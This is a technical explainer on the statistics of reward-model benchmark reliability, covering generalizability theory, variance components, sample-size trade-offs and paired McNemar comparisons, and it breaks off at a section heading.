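# How many comparisons a reliable reward model evaluation needs

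## What a reward model evaluation measures and why its scores vary

A reward model takes in a prompt (a question or request for a language model) and one response, and outputs a single score, with higher scores for better responses. "Better" may mean what people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, what is correct. Developers usually start with an existing language model, add a small output layer that produces the score, and train the whole model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Under the standard training method, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, only differences between scores matter. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3.2 means little unless it is compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

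Reward models have two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, took all its rewards at this stage from a publicly available reward model. The other use is best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026). Developers also filter training data this way. Some instead prompt a general language model to compare two responses and name the better one. Such AI judges serve the same purpose as reward models, and much of the evidence on repeated measurement comes from them.

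Testing a reward model by training a language model against it takes a lot of compute, so benchmarks are used as a substitute. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with candidate responses whose relative quality has already been judged, and it ranks reward models by how often their scores agree with those judgments. Different prompts, responses or raters would have produced somewhat different scores and perhaps a different ranking. The size of the difference depends on how large the benchmark is and how it was built.

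### One prompt, scored two ways

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from the mathematics part of the benchmark. The prompt asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. One response works through the angles and correctly answers that the triangle is acute and scalene. Another states that 80° is greater than 90° and concludes that the triangle is obtuse.

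These two responses and the verdict that the first is better, called the label, make up one comparison. Suppose a reward model gives the correct response 2.1 and the wrong one 1.4 (all scores in this example are invented). That is a hit, and it would still be one if the gap were 0.01. If the scores were reversed, it would be a miss. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons that are hits. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half a hit. Random guessing gets 50 percent. Every comparison in the earlier benchmark *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) consists of a prompt, a better response and a worse one.

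RewardBench 2 mostly uses four responses per prompt, one correct and three wrong. For the triangle they look like this:

| Response | Conclusion | Label | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Acute and scalene | Correct | 2.1 |
| B | Obtuse, because 80° is greater than 90° | Wrong | 1.4 |
| C | Obtuse, because 80° is the largest angle | Wrong | 0.3 |
| D | Obtuse, because 80° is more than 90° | Wrong | 2.6 |

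Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the correct response above all the other candidates. For example, if a prompt has four responses and the model scores the correct one above two of the others but below the third, pairwise scoring counts two correct comparisons and one error, while best-of-four scoring counts only an error. Random guessing gets 25 percent under best-of-four scoring and 50 percent under pairwise scoring, so best-of-four scoring leaves more room between chance and a strong model. The different chance rates also mean that 70 percent on one kind of benchmark is not equivalent to 70 percent on the other.

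### Four things "number of comparisons" can mean

The triangle example has one prompt, four responses and three comparisons, so "how many" is ambiguous even in a small case. Someone planning an evaluation has to choose how many prompts, response pairs per prompt, labels per pair and reward models to include. Having more of one does not make up for having too few of another.

Prompts and pairs are the easiest two to confuse. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes the benchmark RM-Bench as having 1,327 prompts, each with three better and three worse responses. Comparing every better response with every worse one gives nine pairs per prompt, or nearly 12,000 in all. The paper describes the correctness part of another benchmark, PPE, as having 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each. A prompt whose responses split evenly into right and wrong would yield 256 pairs. But 256 pairs about one triangle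 are not 256 independent pieces of evidence, because a reward model that has trouble with angles will get many of them wrong. The pairs also share responses, so a reward model that underrates response A in the table above gets all three comparisons wrong. Correlated pairs also cause problems in training. OpenAI's InstructGPT project had people rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recounts that these pairs were so highly correlated that shuffling them into the data as if they were independent made the reward model overfit.

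Labels per pair is the number of separate verdicts on the same two responses. One is enough for a triangle problem whose answer can be checked, but questions of taste or expert judgment benefit from more. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, three annotators with doctorates independently ranked the reports for each task, then discussed any inconsistencies until they agreed. The extra opinions make the resulting single label more trustworthy, but they don't increase the number of prompts.

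Adding a reward model to a leaderboard doesn't make the existing scores more precise, but it leaves smaller gaps between scores. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models. A set of 100 models forms 4,950 pairs, and many of those pairs have nearly equal scores.

### Where the variation comes from

A reward model's score depends partly on which prompts are in the benchmark. Among the leading models in Malik and colleagues' results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, had the highest mathematics score at 89.8 percent but came fifth overall. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored only 77.6 percent on mathematics but came first overall because of its scores in other categories. On mathematics prompts alone, Gemini would have ranked above Skywork. Two random draws from one pool of prompts will differ much less than mathematics differs from chat, but even a small difference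 can be enough to reverse the order of models with close scores.

Even with the prompts fixed, a reward model's score depends on which responses the benchmark includes. Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and found that reward models slightly preferred responses from the language model they were built on. A benchmark with responses mainly from one model family would therefore give that family's reward models a slight advantage. In the factuality part of the researchers' benchmark, reward models also had more trouble catching errors that language models made naturally than errors the language models had been told to make.

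Razin and colleagues varied both the responses and the subject matter in a more controlled way. They trained two types of reward model from the same language models on the same data. One type computes its score with an added output layer, the other from the probabilities that the language model assigns to the response. Which type did better depended a good deal on the test set. The output-layer type tended to do better when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, while the other type did as well or better on mathematics and code.

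Labels vary with the labeller, sometimes widely. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test portion of HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences. One AI model acting as arbitrator confirmed 191 labels as wrong. When two more arbitrators from other companies were added, at least two of the three agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. Other benchmarks have more consistent labels. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that when three further AI judges annotated all 2,400 responses again, the preferred response stayed the same in 91.7 percent of pairs and reversed in 1.2 percent.

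A finished reward model that outputs a number gives nearly the same scores when it is run again. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) rescored responses with three reward models on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, and the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or higher. But when they trained a small reward model repeatedly under one configuration, the resulting models ordered 15 to 19 percent of pairs of responses to the same prompt differently. This variation matters for a claim that one training method beats another, because a single trained model is only one of those the method might have produced. Someone choosing a particular reward model to download can ignore it.

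AI judges are less consistent than models with a numerical output. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two language models' answers to 500 prompts twice, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The verdict changed on 21.2 percent of prompts, but the total score moved by only about one point because changes in one direction mostly cancelled changes in the other. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found that the share of verdicts that flipped on identical reruns ranged from 0.13 to 9.7 percent, depending on the judge.

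All of these sources affect every benchmark score at once. The next section presents a theory for splitting the total variation into components, one for each source and others for their interactions.

### Repeatable and useful are different things

An evaluation is reliable if repeating it would give the same ranking. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses a narrow sense of repeating, in which the same judge sees the same responses again. The sense that matters for sample size is stricter, because the repeat uses new prompts, new responses and new raters of the same general kind. An evaluation is valid if its ranking predicts something useful, such as which reward model will pick better responses or train a better language model. A ranking must be reliable to predict much, but a reliable ranking may still predict the wrong thing, and more comparisons of the same sort will not fix that.

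Wrong labels are one way this can happen. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for mislabelled items by finding those on which stronger models agreed less with the official answer than weaker ones did. In one item on Japanese business etiquette, for example, the response labelled as better claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Most reward models agreed with such labels about 38 percent of the time, but Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the overall leader mentioned above, agreed with 78 percent of them. Land and Bikel suspect that benchmark data leaked into its training or that its developers tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, though they cannot tell which from the responses alone. Either way, the model would receive the same undeserved points each time the benchmark was rerun.

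A mismatch between test and use has a similar effect even when every label is right. Benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt, but filtering a training set requires comparing responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models that differed only in how the training treated each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the variant with the best pairwise accuracy (76.1 percent against 75.3) selected responses that people had rated 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. The selection gap had the same sign in all five pairs of training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. RewardBench 2 scores track best-of-N selection closely but can fail to predict the results of RLHF.

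### What the reader has to decide

How reliable an evaluation needs to be depends on its use. When it is used to choose between two reward models, both models score the same comparisons, so a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. Anything that lowers them equally doesn't change the difference between them. Only the comparisons that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the choice.

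Ordering a leaderboard is more demanding because it requires many such choices, most of them between closely ranked models. Yorke's three identical runs placed the same language model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28, though its total score barely changed. Ayyagari ranked ten language models and found that, with the main judge, between four and six of the nine neighbouring pairs were statistically indistinguishable. This was mostly due to the limited number of prompts, a problem that even a perfectly consistent judge would not have solved. Such uncertainty is acceptable for a reader who only needs to know which models belong near the top, but probably not for one who needs to distinguish fourth place from fifth.

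Certifying that a reward model reaches a given level, such as being right at least 90 percent of the time, differs from comparing two models because effects shared by both no longer cancel. Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Yet across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on the two benchmarks correlated at 0.97, though including some deliberately bad models inflated that figure. The harder test therefore lowered the scores but largely preserved the ranking. An absolute accuracy applies only to a particular set of prompts, responses and labels, and faulty labels limit how high it can be. In the hardest chat portion of RM-Bench, Land and Bikel flagged 32 percent of the items they analysed as probably mislabelled. If all those flags are right, a flawless reward model would score about 68 percent on those items and fail a 90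 percent certification.

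## The theory of reliability: splitting score variation into its sources

Educational testing faced this problem long before reward models existed. A pupil's essay mark depends on the topic and the marker as well as on how well the pupil writes, and an exam board with a fixed budget has to choose between more topics and more markers. Generalizability theory is a framework for making that choice. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam gave the first full account in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a widely cited textbook. The older approach, classical test theory, divides a score into a true part and a single error term. As Lee and Harris (2025) point out in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, that term combines every source of error, so the board cannot use it to decide whether to add topics or markers.

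Here the reward model takes the place of the pupil, and the facets (the conditions that could have varied) are the prompts, the response pairs and the labels. A reward model's true accuracy, or "universe score", is its average over all the prompts, pairs and labels that the evaluator would have accepted in place of the ones used. The evaluator decides what is acceptable. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, imagines one investigator who wants essays rated by college instructors with doctorates and another who wants them rated by high school teachers. Neither is wrong, but a reliability figure for the first may be of little use to the second. Likewise, a reliability figure for a reward model tested on code may be of little use to a company that needs the model for general chat.

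### Which variation can change the ranking

Here m stands for a reward model, p for a prompt, c for a pair of responses and r for a label. Each pair belongs to one prompt, and each label belongs to one pair. The notation c:p means "pairs within prompts". School tests are often structured this way. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides, describes a map-reading test in which fourth graders answered six or seven questions on each of four passages. Questions about the same passage are like pairs from the same prompt.

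A single score is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The theory treats that score as a sum:

score = overall average + m + p + c:p + r:c:p + mp + mc:p + residual

The m term is how far this reward model's true accuracy is above or below the average model's. The next three terms are main effects of the conditions, which capture how much harder or easier some prompts, pairs and labels are to agree with, regardless of the model. The mp term is an interaction, which is how much better or worse this model does on this prompt than its general ability and the prompt's general difficulty would predict. The mc:p term is the same kind of interaction for a single pair, and the residual is everything else, including differences between labels. The variance components are the variances of these terms across models, prompts, pairs or labels.

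An invented example shows why the main effects don't matter for a ranking. Each number is the percentage of pairs that a model gets right on one of three prompts.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 85 | +5 |
| Hard for both | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| Suits B | 70 | 85 | −15 |

Adding ten more prompts like the second would lower both averages, but A would still score five points higher than B on each of those prompts. The third prompt is no harder for B than the others, yet including it puts B ahead overall, 75 to 73. A benchmark that happened to contain more prompts like the third would produce a different ranking.

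According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), main effects cancel out of a comparison only when the models are evaluated under the same conditions with the same weights. Leaderboards can violate this without anyone noticing, for example when long responses exceed one model's input limit and the scoring script skips those items. Similarly, according to *Measured or Real?* (2026), a test configuration that some models are never evaluated on adds a bias that more items do not reduce.

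When every reward model prefers the same response, a wrong label changes all their scores by the same amount and leaves the ranking intact. When the models disagree, a wrong label gives credit to the models that chose the worse response instead of those that chose the better one. Label noise therefore distorts the ranking mostly through comparisons on which the models disagree, and in this notation that distortion is part of the residual.

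### Relative error, Eρ² and Φ

Averaging over more conditions shrinks each component, but only by the number of separate draws behind it. With n_p prompts, n_c pairs per prompt and n_r labels per pair, the variance of the errors that can reorder the models is

σ²(δ) = σ²(mp)/n_p + σ²(mc:p)/(n_p n_c) + σ²(residual)/(n_p n_c n_r)

This is the relative error variance. Its square root, σ(δ), is in the same units as accuracy, so a value of 0.01 is one percentage point. The number of prompts divides all three terms, while the number of labels divides only the last.

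The generalizability coefficient compares the error with the real differences between models:

Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(δ)]

Eρ² runs from 0 to 1. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, notes that it roughly equals the expected correlation between scores from two independently drawn tests of the same design. So an Eρ² of 0.90 means that a benchmark rebuilt from scratch with new prompts would give scores correlating at about 0.90 with the old ones. Even then, if the true accuracies and the errors both follow a bell curve, about one pair of models in seven would change places between the two benchmarks. At 0.50, it would be one pair in three.

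Certifying a level of accuracy calls for the absolute error variance σ²(Δ), which adds the main effects to the relative error:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(p)/n_p + σ²(c:p)/(n_p n_c) + σ²(r:c:p)/(n_p n_c n_r)

Putting σ²(Δ) in place of σ²(δ) in the coefficient gives Φ, the dependability coefficient, which can never exceed Eρ² for the same design.

### A decision study with invented numbers

A decision study uses estimates of the variance components to predict how reliable different designs would be before anyone runs them. No published study appears to have estimated these components for a standard reward model benchmark, so the following values are illustrative: σ²(m) = 0.0009, σ²(mp) = 0.02, σ²(mc:p) = 0.03 and a residual of 0.05. The value of σ²(m) means that the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of three percentage points. All four designs in the table use 1,000 labels.

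| Design | σ²(δ) | σ(δ), in points | Eρ², models spread by 3 points | Eρ², models spread by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one pair each | 0.00010 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 500 prompts, two pairs each | 0.00012 | 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 250 prompts, four pairs each | 0.00016 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 500 prompts, one pair each, two labels per pair | 0.00015 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

For the first design the sum is (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05)/1,000 = 0.0001, so the coefficient is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0001) = 0.90. Spreading the same number of labels over fewer prompts lowers the coefficient each time, but going from 1,000 prompts to 250 lowers it by only 0.05. With 500 prompts, labelling one pair per prompt twice is slightly worse than labelling two different pairs once each, because a second label reduces only the residual, while a second pair also reduces the model-by-pair component.

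Moving to the last column changes reliability far more than moving between rows. This column keeps every error component the same but assumes that the models differ by a standard deviation of one point (σ²(m) = 0.0001), which is closer to the spread among the leaders on a crowded leaderboard. The reliability of the best design falls from 0.90 to 0.50. To return to 0.90, σ²(δ) has to shrink to a ninth of σ²(m), which takes 9,000 prompts with one pair each.

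There is a shortcut for that last calculation. The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts the reliability of a test K times as long as one with reliability ρ:

ρ_K = Kρ / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.50 and K = 9, the formula gives 4.5/5, or 0.90. It also shows why high targets require many more items. Brennan (2003) calculates that raising a coefficient from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22 percent more items, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111 percent more. In the first design, the second increase would require about 2,110 prompts instead of 1,000.

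Spearman–Brown correctly predicts the effect of adding independent prompts, but not of adding pairs or labels to existing prompts. A benchmark of 500 prompts with one pair each has an Eρ² of 0.82 under the three-point spread. The formula predicts 0.90 for twice as many comparisons, but adding a second pair to each prompt raises Eρ² only to 0.88. The gap can be much wider. Brennan reanalyses data from a California science assessment in which pupils did five practical tasks and raters marked each one. With one rater, the coefficient was 0.70. Spearman–Brown predicted 0.82 from doubling the number of ratings, but a second rater raised it only to 0.72, because almost all the error came from pupils being good at some tasks and bad at others. Ten tasks with one rater gave 0.82 from the same number of ratings.

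The formula for σ²(δ) also limits how much adding pairs per prompt can help. With 250 prompts, the first term is 0.00008 however many pairs each prompt has, so Eρ² can't go above 0.92 under the wide spread or 0.56 under the narrow one. Under the invented components, a benchmark shaped like RM-Bench, with 1,327 prompts and nine pairs each, would need nearly 12,000 comparisons to give about as much precision as 4,600 comparisons on separate prompts. Even 4,600 is probably too high, because the formula treats pairs that share responses as separate draws.

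Calculating the error in absolute scores requires three more invented variance components: 0.05 for prompts, 0.03 for pairs and 0.01 for labels. Together with the earlier components, they add up to 0.19, the variance of a right-or-wrong score when average accuracy is about 74 percent. In the first design, the absolute error variance is 0.00019 and Φ is 0.83. The standard error is 1.4 points, compared with 1.0 for relative error. Eρ² would also fall to 0.83 if each reward model had its own sample of 1,000 prompts, because the prompt, pair and label effects would no longer cancel when the models were compared.

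The calculations so far weight all prompts equally. Many benchmarks instead average within categories and then average the category scores, which can lower reliability when one category is small. The error variance of a weighted sum is the sum of each part's error variance times its squared weight. Suppose 900 prompts are about chat and 100 about mathematics, each category counts for half the total, and each prompt contributes the same 0.10 of error variance as before. The total error variance is 0.25 × 0.10/900 + 0.25 × 0.10/100, or 0.00028, almost three times the figure for 1,000 equally weighted prompts. Eρ² drops from 0.90 to 0.76. Moving prompts from chat to mathematics would recover the loss without increasing the total number of prompts.

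### Estimating the components

A pilot study can supply real values, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small one that varies whatever will vary in actual use. The oldest method uses mean squares from the analysis of variance. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations free to vary. Three matter here, for a pilot with one label per pair:

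- MS(m) measures how far the models' averages lie from the overall average.
- MS(mp) measures how far each model's result on each prompt lies from what the model's average and the prompt's average predict.
- MS(mc:p) measures the same kind of departure for individual pairs within a prompt.

Each contains the variation from the levels below it, so subtraction isolates the components:

σ²(m) = [MS(m) − MS(mp)] / (n_p n_c)

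σ²(mp) = [MS(mp) − MS(mc:p)] / n_c

σ²(mc:p) + σ²(residual) = MS(mc:p)

For example, with 250 prompts, four pairs per prompt and the invented components from the decision study, the expected mean squares are 1.06, 0.16 and 0.08. Then (1.06 − 0.16)/1,000 = 0.0009 and (0.16 − 0.08)/4 = 0.02. A real pilot would give noisier values. If MS(mc:p) exceeds MS(mp), the estimate of σ²(mp) is negative, although a variance cannot be negative. The usual practice is to set such estimates to zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does.

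The same mean squares give Cronbach's alpha, the most familiar reliability statistic in the social sciences. When each prompt has one pair with one label, alpha is identical to the estimate of Eρ². With several pairs per prompt, alpha still works if the evaluator first averages each model's score within each prompt. In the example, this gives 1 − 0.16/1.06 = 0.85, matching the decision study. Treating all 1,000 pairs as separate items instead gives about 0.91, because the calculation ignores that the pairs come in groups of four. Lee and Harris describe the same kind of mistake with testing occasions. Alpha from a single sitting ignores day-to-day variation, so it tends to overstate how reliably scores generalize across days.

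The third equation above does not separate two of the components. When a reward model disagrees with the only label on a pair, the model may misjudge that sort of pair or the labeller may have made a mistake, and a single label can't distinguish the two. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, notes that separating an interaction from noise takes repeated trials of the same combination. A reward model with a numerical output gives practically the same score when rerun, so only a second, independent label can separate the interaction from the label noise here. An AI judge also adds its own noise, which rerunning the judge can isolate, but the label noise still can't be separated from the interaction that way.

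The fused value of 0.08 is enough to predict the reliability of every design with one label per pair, including the first three in the table, but not to decide whether to buy second labels. With two labels on each of 500 pairs, reliability would be 0.88 if all of the 0.08 were label noise and 0.82 if none of it were. A pilot with a single pair per prompt also leaves the model-by-prompt component fused with the others, so it can't be used to estimate how much a second pair per prompt would improve reliability.

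Mean squares treat right-or-wrong scores as ordinary numbers and work best when every prompt has the same number of pairs. A logistic mixed model avoids both restrictions. It describes the log-odds of a correct verdict, that is, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log-odds(correct) = average + θ_m + β_p + κ_c:p + γ_mp

The last four terms are drawn from bell curves with unknown variances, and the software finds the variances that make the observed hits and misses most likely. The statistical model already includes random right-or-wrong noise, so that noise needs no separate component. Having one label per pair is still a limitation, because a separate effect for each combination of model and pair would rest on a single observation. The estimated variances are in log-odds, so the evaluator has to convert them before using them in the formula for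 σ²(δ). The simplest way is to simulate hits and misses from the fitted model.

The log-odds scale makes it easier to see that easy benchmarks measure strong models less precisely. Ignoring differences between prompts, a gap of 0.16 in log-odds between two models is about three points when both are near 75 percent accuracy, but less than one point near 95 percent. Stanford AIMS Lab measures the information in one response as P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. This is 0.19 at 75 percent and 0.05 at 95 percent, so placing a model on this scale with the same precision takes about four times as many comparisons at 95 percent as at 75 percent. A high Eρ² across all models can hide this problem, because the benchmark may separate weak models from middling ones very well but barely separate the best models from each other.

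### How many pairs per prompt to buy

The decision study held the number of labels constant and treated prompts as free, so one pair per prompt was always best. But prompts may be the expensive part, especially if experts write them. Let a prompt cost k_p and each pair, including its responses and one label, cost k_c. The total cost is then n_p(k_p + n_c k_c). If σ²(w) = σ²(mc:p) + σ²(residual) is the variation within a prompt, the relative error variance is [σ²(mp) + σ²(w)/n_c]/n_p.

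Multiplying cost by error variance removes n_p:

(k_p + n_c k_c) × [σ²(mp) + σ²(w)/n_c]

The design that makes this product smallest gives the least error for any budget. Expanding it leaves two terms that depend on n_c. One, k_c σ²(mp) n_c, grows with the number of pairs, and the other, k_p σ²(w)/n_c, shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

n_c = √[ (k_p/k_c) × (σ²(w)/σ²(mp)) ]

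The budget does not appear. A richer evaluator should buy more prompts and keep the same number of pairs on each.

With the invented components, the second ratio is 0.08/0.02, or 4. If a prompt costs as much as a pair, the best number of pairs per prompt is two, but the advantage over one is tiny. The price of 1,000 prompts with one pair each would also buy 667 prompts with two pairs each, which would raise Eρ² from 0.90 to 0.91. Four pairs on each of 400 prompts would cost the same and give 0.90 again. If a prompt costs nine times as much as a pair, the best number rises to six. The price of 1,000 single-pair prompts then buys 667 prompts with six pairs each, and Eρ² reaches 0.95. If prompts cost almost nothing because the evaluator can sample them from a log of user requests, the formula gives less than one pair, which in practice means one.

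The same reasoning gives the best number of labels per pair as √[(k_c/k_r) × (σ²(residual)/σ²(mc:p))], where k_c is now the cost of producing a pair without labels and k_r is the cost of one label. Generating two short responses usually costs far less than having a person read and compare them, so for relative error one label per pair is often best. Long research reports could be an exception if an AI judge labels them cheaply.

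### The ceiling that more prompts cannot lift

Suppose a single language model wrote all the candidate responses in a benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they were built on, so a different writer might produce a different ranking. Call the writer g, and let σ²(mg) be the variance of this interaction between reward models and writers. With n_g writers, each answering every prompt, the relative error gains the term σ²(mg)/n_g. The number of prompts does not appear in it. As prompts increase without limit, Eρ² approaches

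σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mg)/n_g]

Give σ²(mg) an invented value of 0.0003, a third of the true variance between models in the wide-spread case. One writer then means a ceiling of 0.75. The design with 1,000 prompts reaches 0.69, and multiplying the prompts by ten brings it to 0.74. Using four writers on the original 1,000 prompts would give 0.84 and raise the ceiling to 0.92. (These figures leave out any three-way interaction between model, writer and prompt.)

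*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the same ceiling for benchmarks that rely on one AI judge, and reports that on three of its four benchmarks, a single judge could not have reached conventional reliability with any number of items. The ceiling depends on which judges count as acceptable alternatives and would be higher for a set of near-identical judges, so the paper regards a reliability figure as undetermined unless the set of judges is stated. In an unrelated setting, *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) projects that doubling the number of measuring instruments from five to ten would raise its coefficient from 0.35 to 0.52, while doubling the repeats within each instrument would raise it only to 0.38.

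This term can't be estimated from data with only one writer, because nobody can observe what happens when the writer changes. Any amount by which that writer raises or lowers a particular reward model's score is counted as part of the model's ability. In the example, the estimate of σ²(m) would be 0.0012 instead of 0.0009, and an evaluator would calculate an Eρ² of 0.92 for a design whose real value is 0.69. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". It also applies to a single pool of annotators, a single set of labelling instructions or a single AI judge. If the only judge rates long answers higher, reward models that do the same will score well on every new sample of prompts, and a high coefficient will partly reflect reliable measurement of their preference for length.

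Rerunning a model can create similar false confidence. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English, points out that agreement between repeated runs of one model under one instruction supports conclusions only about that model and instruction.

Holding a condition constant is sometimes reasonable. A company that will use a reward model only to choose among the outputs of its own language model doesn't need to know how the ranking would change with other writers. For this company, σ²(mg) reflects real differences between the candidates and belongs in the numerator of the coefficient. Such a facet is called fixed. In Brennan's 1992 worked example, with three essay topics and two raters, the coefficient is 0.74 for someone who wants to generalize to other topics and 0.88 for someone who will always use the same three. Both coefficients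 come from the same data, but the second supports no claim about other topics. Benchmark categories are usually fixed, since a new edition would have new mathematics prompts but would still have a mathematics section. A reward model's strength in mathematics is then part of what the total score measures, and the prompts within the section are the random sample.

### The coefficient depends on the models in the sample

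Eρ² is a flawed description of a benchmark because it also depends on which reward models were tested. Its numerator is the spread among those models, so adding a few terrible ones raises the coefficient even if every prompt and label stays the same. With 1,000 prompts and one pair each, the invented components give 0.50 for models spread by one point, 0.90 for three points and 0.99 for ten. Deliberately bad models inflated the correlation between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 in the same way.

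This objection is correct, so statements such as "this benchmark has a reliability of 0.95" need to specify the models. It affects the decision study much less. Lee and Harris observe that reliability coefficients are sensitive to the group tested, while the standard error of measurement is relatively insensitive to it. In the example, σ(δ) stays at one point throughout. An evaluator can therefore estimate the error components from a broad collection of models, then insert the much smaller σ²(m) of the models in contention. This is an approximation, because strong models may interact with prompts differently from weak ones. A pilot with models near the relevant level would be safer.

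An evaluator can also judge a benchmark without using the spread of true accuracies. Brennan describes Michael Kane's proposal to divide the standard error by the largest error tolerable for the purpose. If an evaluator is willing to choose a reward model up to two points worse than the best, a σ(δ) of one point gives a ratio of 0.5. If the evaluator can tolerate only half a point, the ratio is 2 and the benchmark is too small, whatever its coefficient. When the tolerance equals the standard deviation of the true accuracies, a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to an Eρ² of 0.80.

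When only a few models are tested, the estimate of σ²(m) is itself imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated a generalizability coefficient from five language models and got a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, nearly the whole scale. More prompts would not have fixed this, because five models are too few to estimate precisely how much models in general differ.

Even a well-estimated σ(δ) is an average over the group. For two models picked at random from the group, the error in the difference between their scores is σ(δ) multiplied by √2, or 1.4 points in the first design. Two reward models trained from the same language model will probably get many of the same pairs wrong, which makes the error in their difference smaller. The error may be larger for models of very different kinds. To choose between two particular models, it is better to count the comparisons on which they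 disagree.

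## How many comparisons separate two reward models

Suppose two reward models have scored the same 1,000 comparisons, each from a different prompt. Model A got 77.5 percent right and model B got 74.5 percent (all figures for A and B are invented). The usual first step is to put an error bar on each score. If the comparisons are a random sample of those the evaluator might have used, an accuracy of p on n comparisons has a standard error of

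SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

The standard error is 1.3 points for A and 1.4 for B. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it with every benchmark score. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so A's runs from 74.9 to 80.1 and B's from 71.8 to 77.2. The standard error of the gap between them is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 1.9 points. The three-point gap is 1.6 standard errors, so it is not statistically significant by the usual convention, which requires more than 1.96. Two equally good models would show a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time.

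A and B were tested on the same prompts, and the two error bars don't account for this. That calculation would be right if each model had been tested on a separate set.

### Counting only the disagreements

The full results contain more information than the two totals:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 700 | 75 |
| A wrong | 45 | 180 |

Subtract B's result from A's on each comparison. The difference is +1 on 75 comparisons, −1 on 45 and 0 on the other 880. The discordance rate d is the share of comparisons that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, here 0.12. The gap δ is (75 − 45)/1,000, or 0.03. (This δ has nothing to do with the one in σ²(δ), the symbol for relative error variance.) The average squared difference is d, so the variance of the differences is d − δ², as Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, also derives. The standard error of the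 gap is then

SE = √[(d − δ²)/n]

This comes to 1.1 points instead of 1.9, and the same three-point gap is now clearly significant.

McNemar's test gives nearly the same result with a simpler calculation. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B. The test divides the imbalance by its standard deviation under that assumption, which gives (75 − 45)/√(75 + 45) = 2.7. A split at least this uneven would then occur less than 1% of the time. The formula doesn't include the 880 agreements. If the benchmark had 8,000 more comparisons that both models got right, the test result would be identical, although the gap would shrink to about a third of a point.

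The choice of McNemar test version matters when there are few disagreements but hardly matters when there are hundreds. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with at most 100 matched pairs. The exact test, the traditional choice for small samples, had an average false positive rate of 2 percent against a target of 5 percent, so it misses more real differences than necessary. The "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, performed better, and its false positive rate never exceeded 5 percent in these scenarios. In one medical study with 22 disagreements, split 16 to 6, the exact p-value was 0.053 and the mid-p value was 0.035.

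A leaderboard with one error bar per model can mislead because those error bars don't account for pairing. Two near-copies of the same reward model may disagree on so few comparisons that a half-point gap is significant, even though each score has an error bar of more than a point. Wang gives a similar argument against error bars based on comparing every model with one fixed baseline.

### From a gap to a sample size

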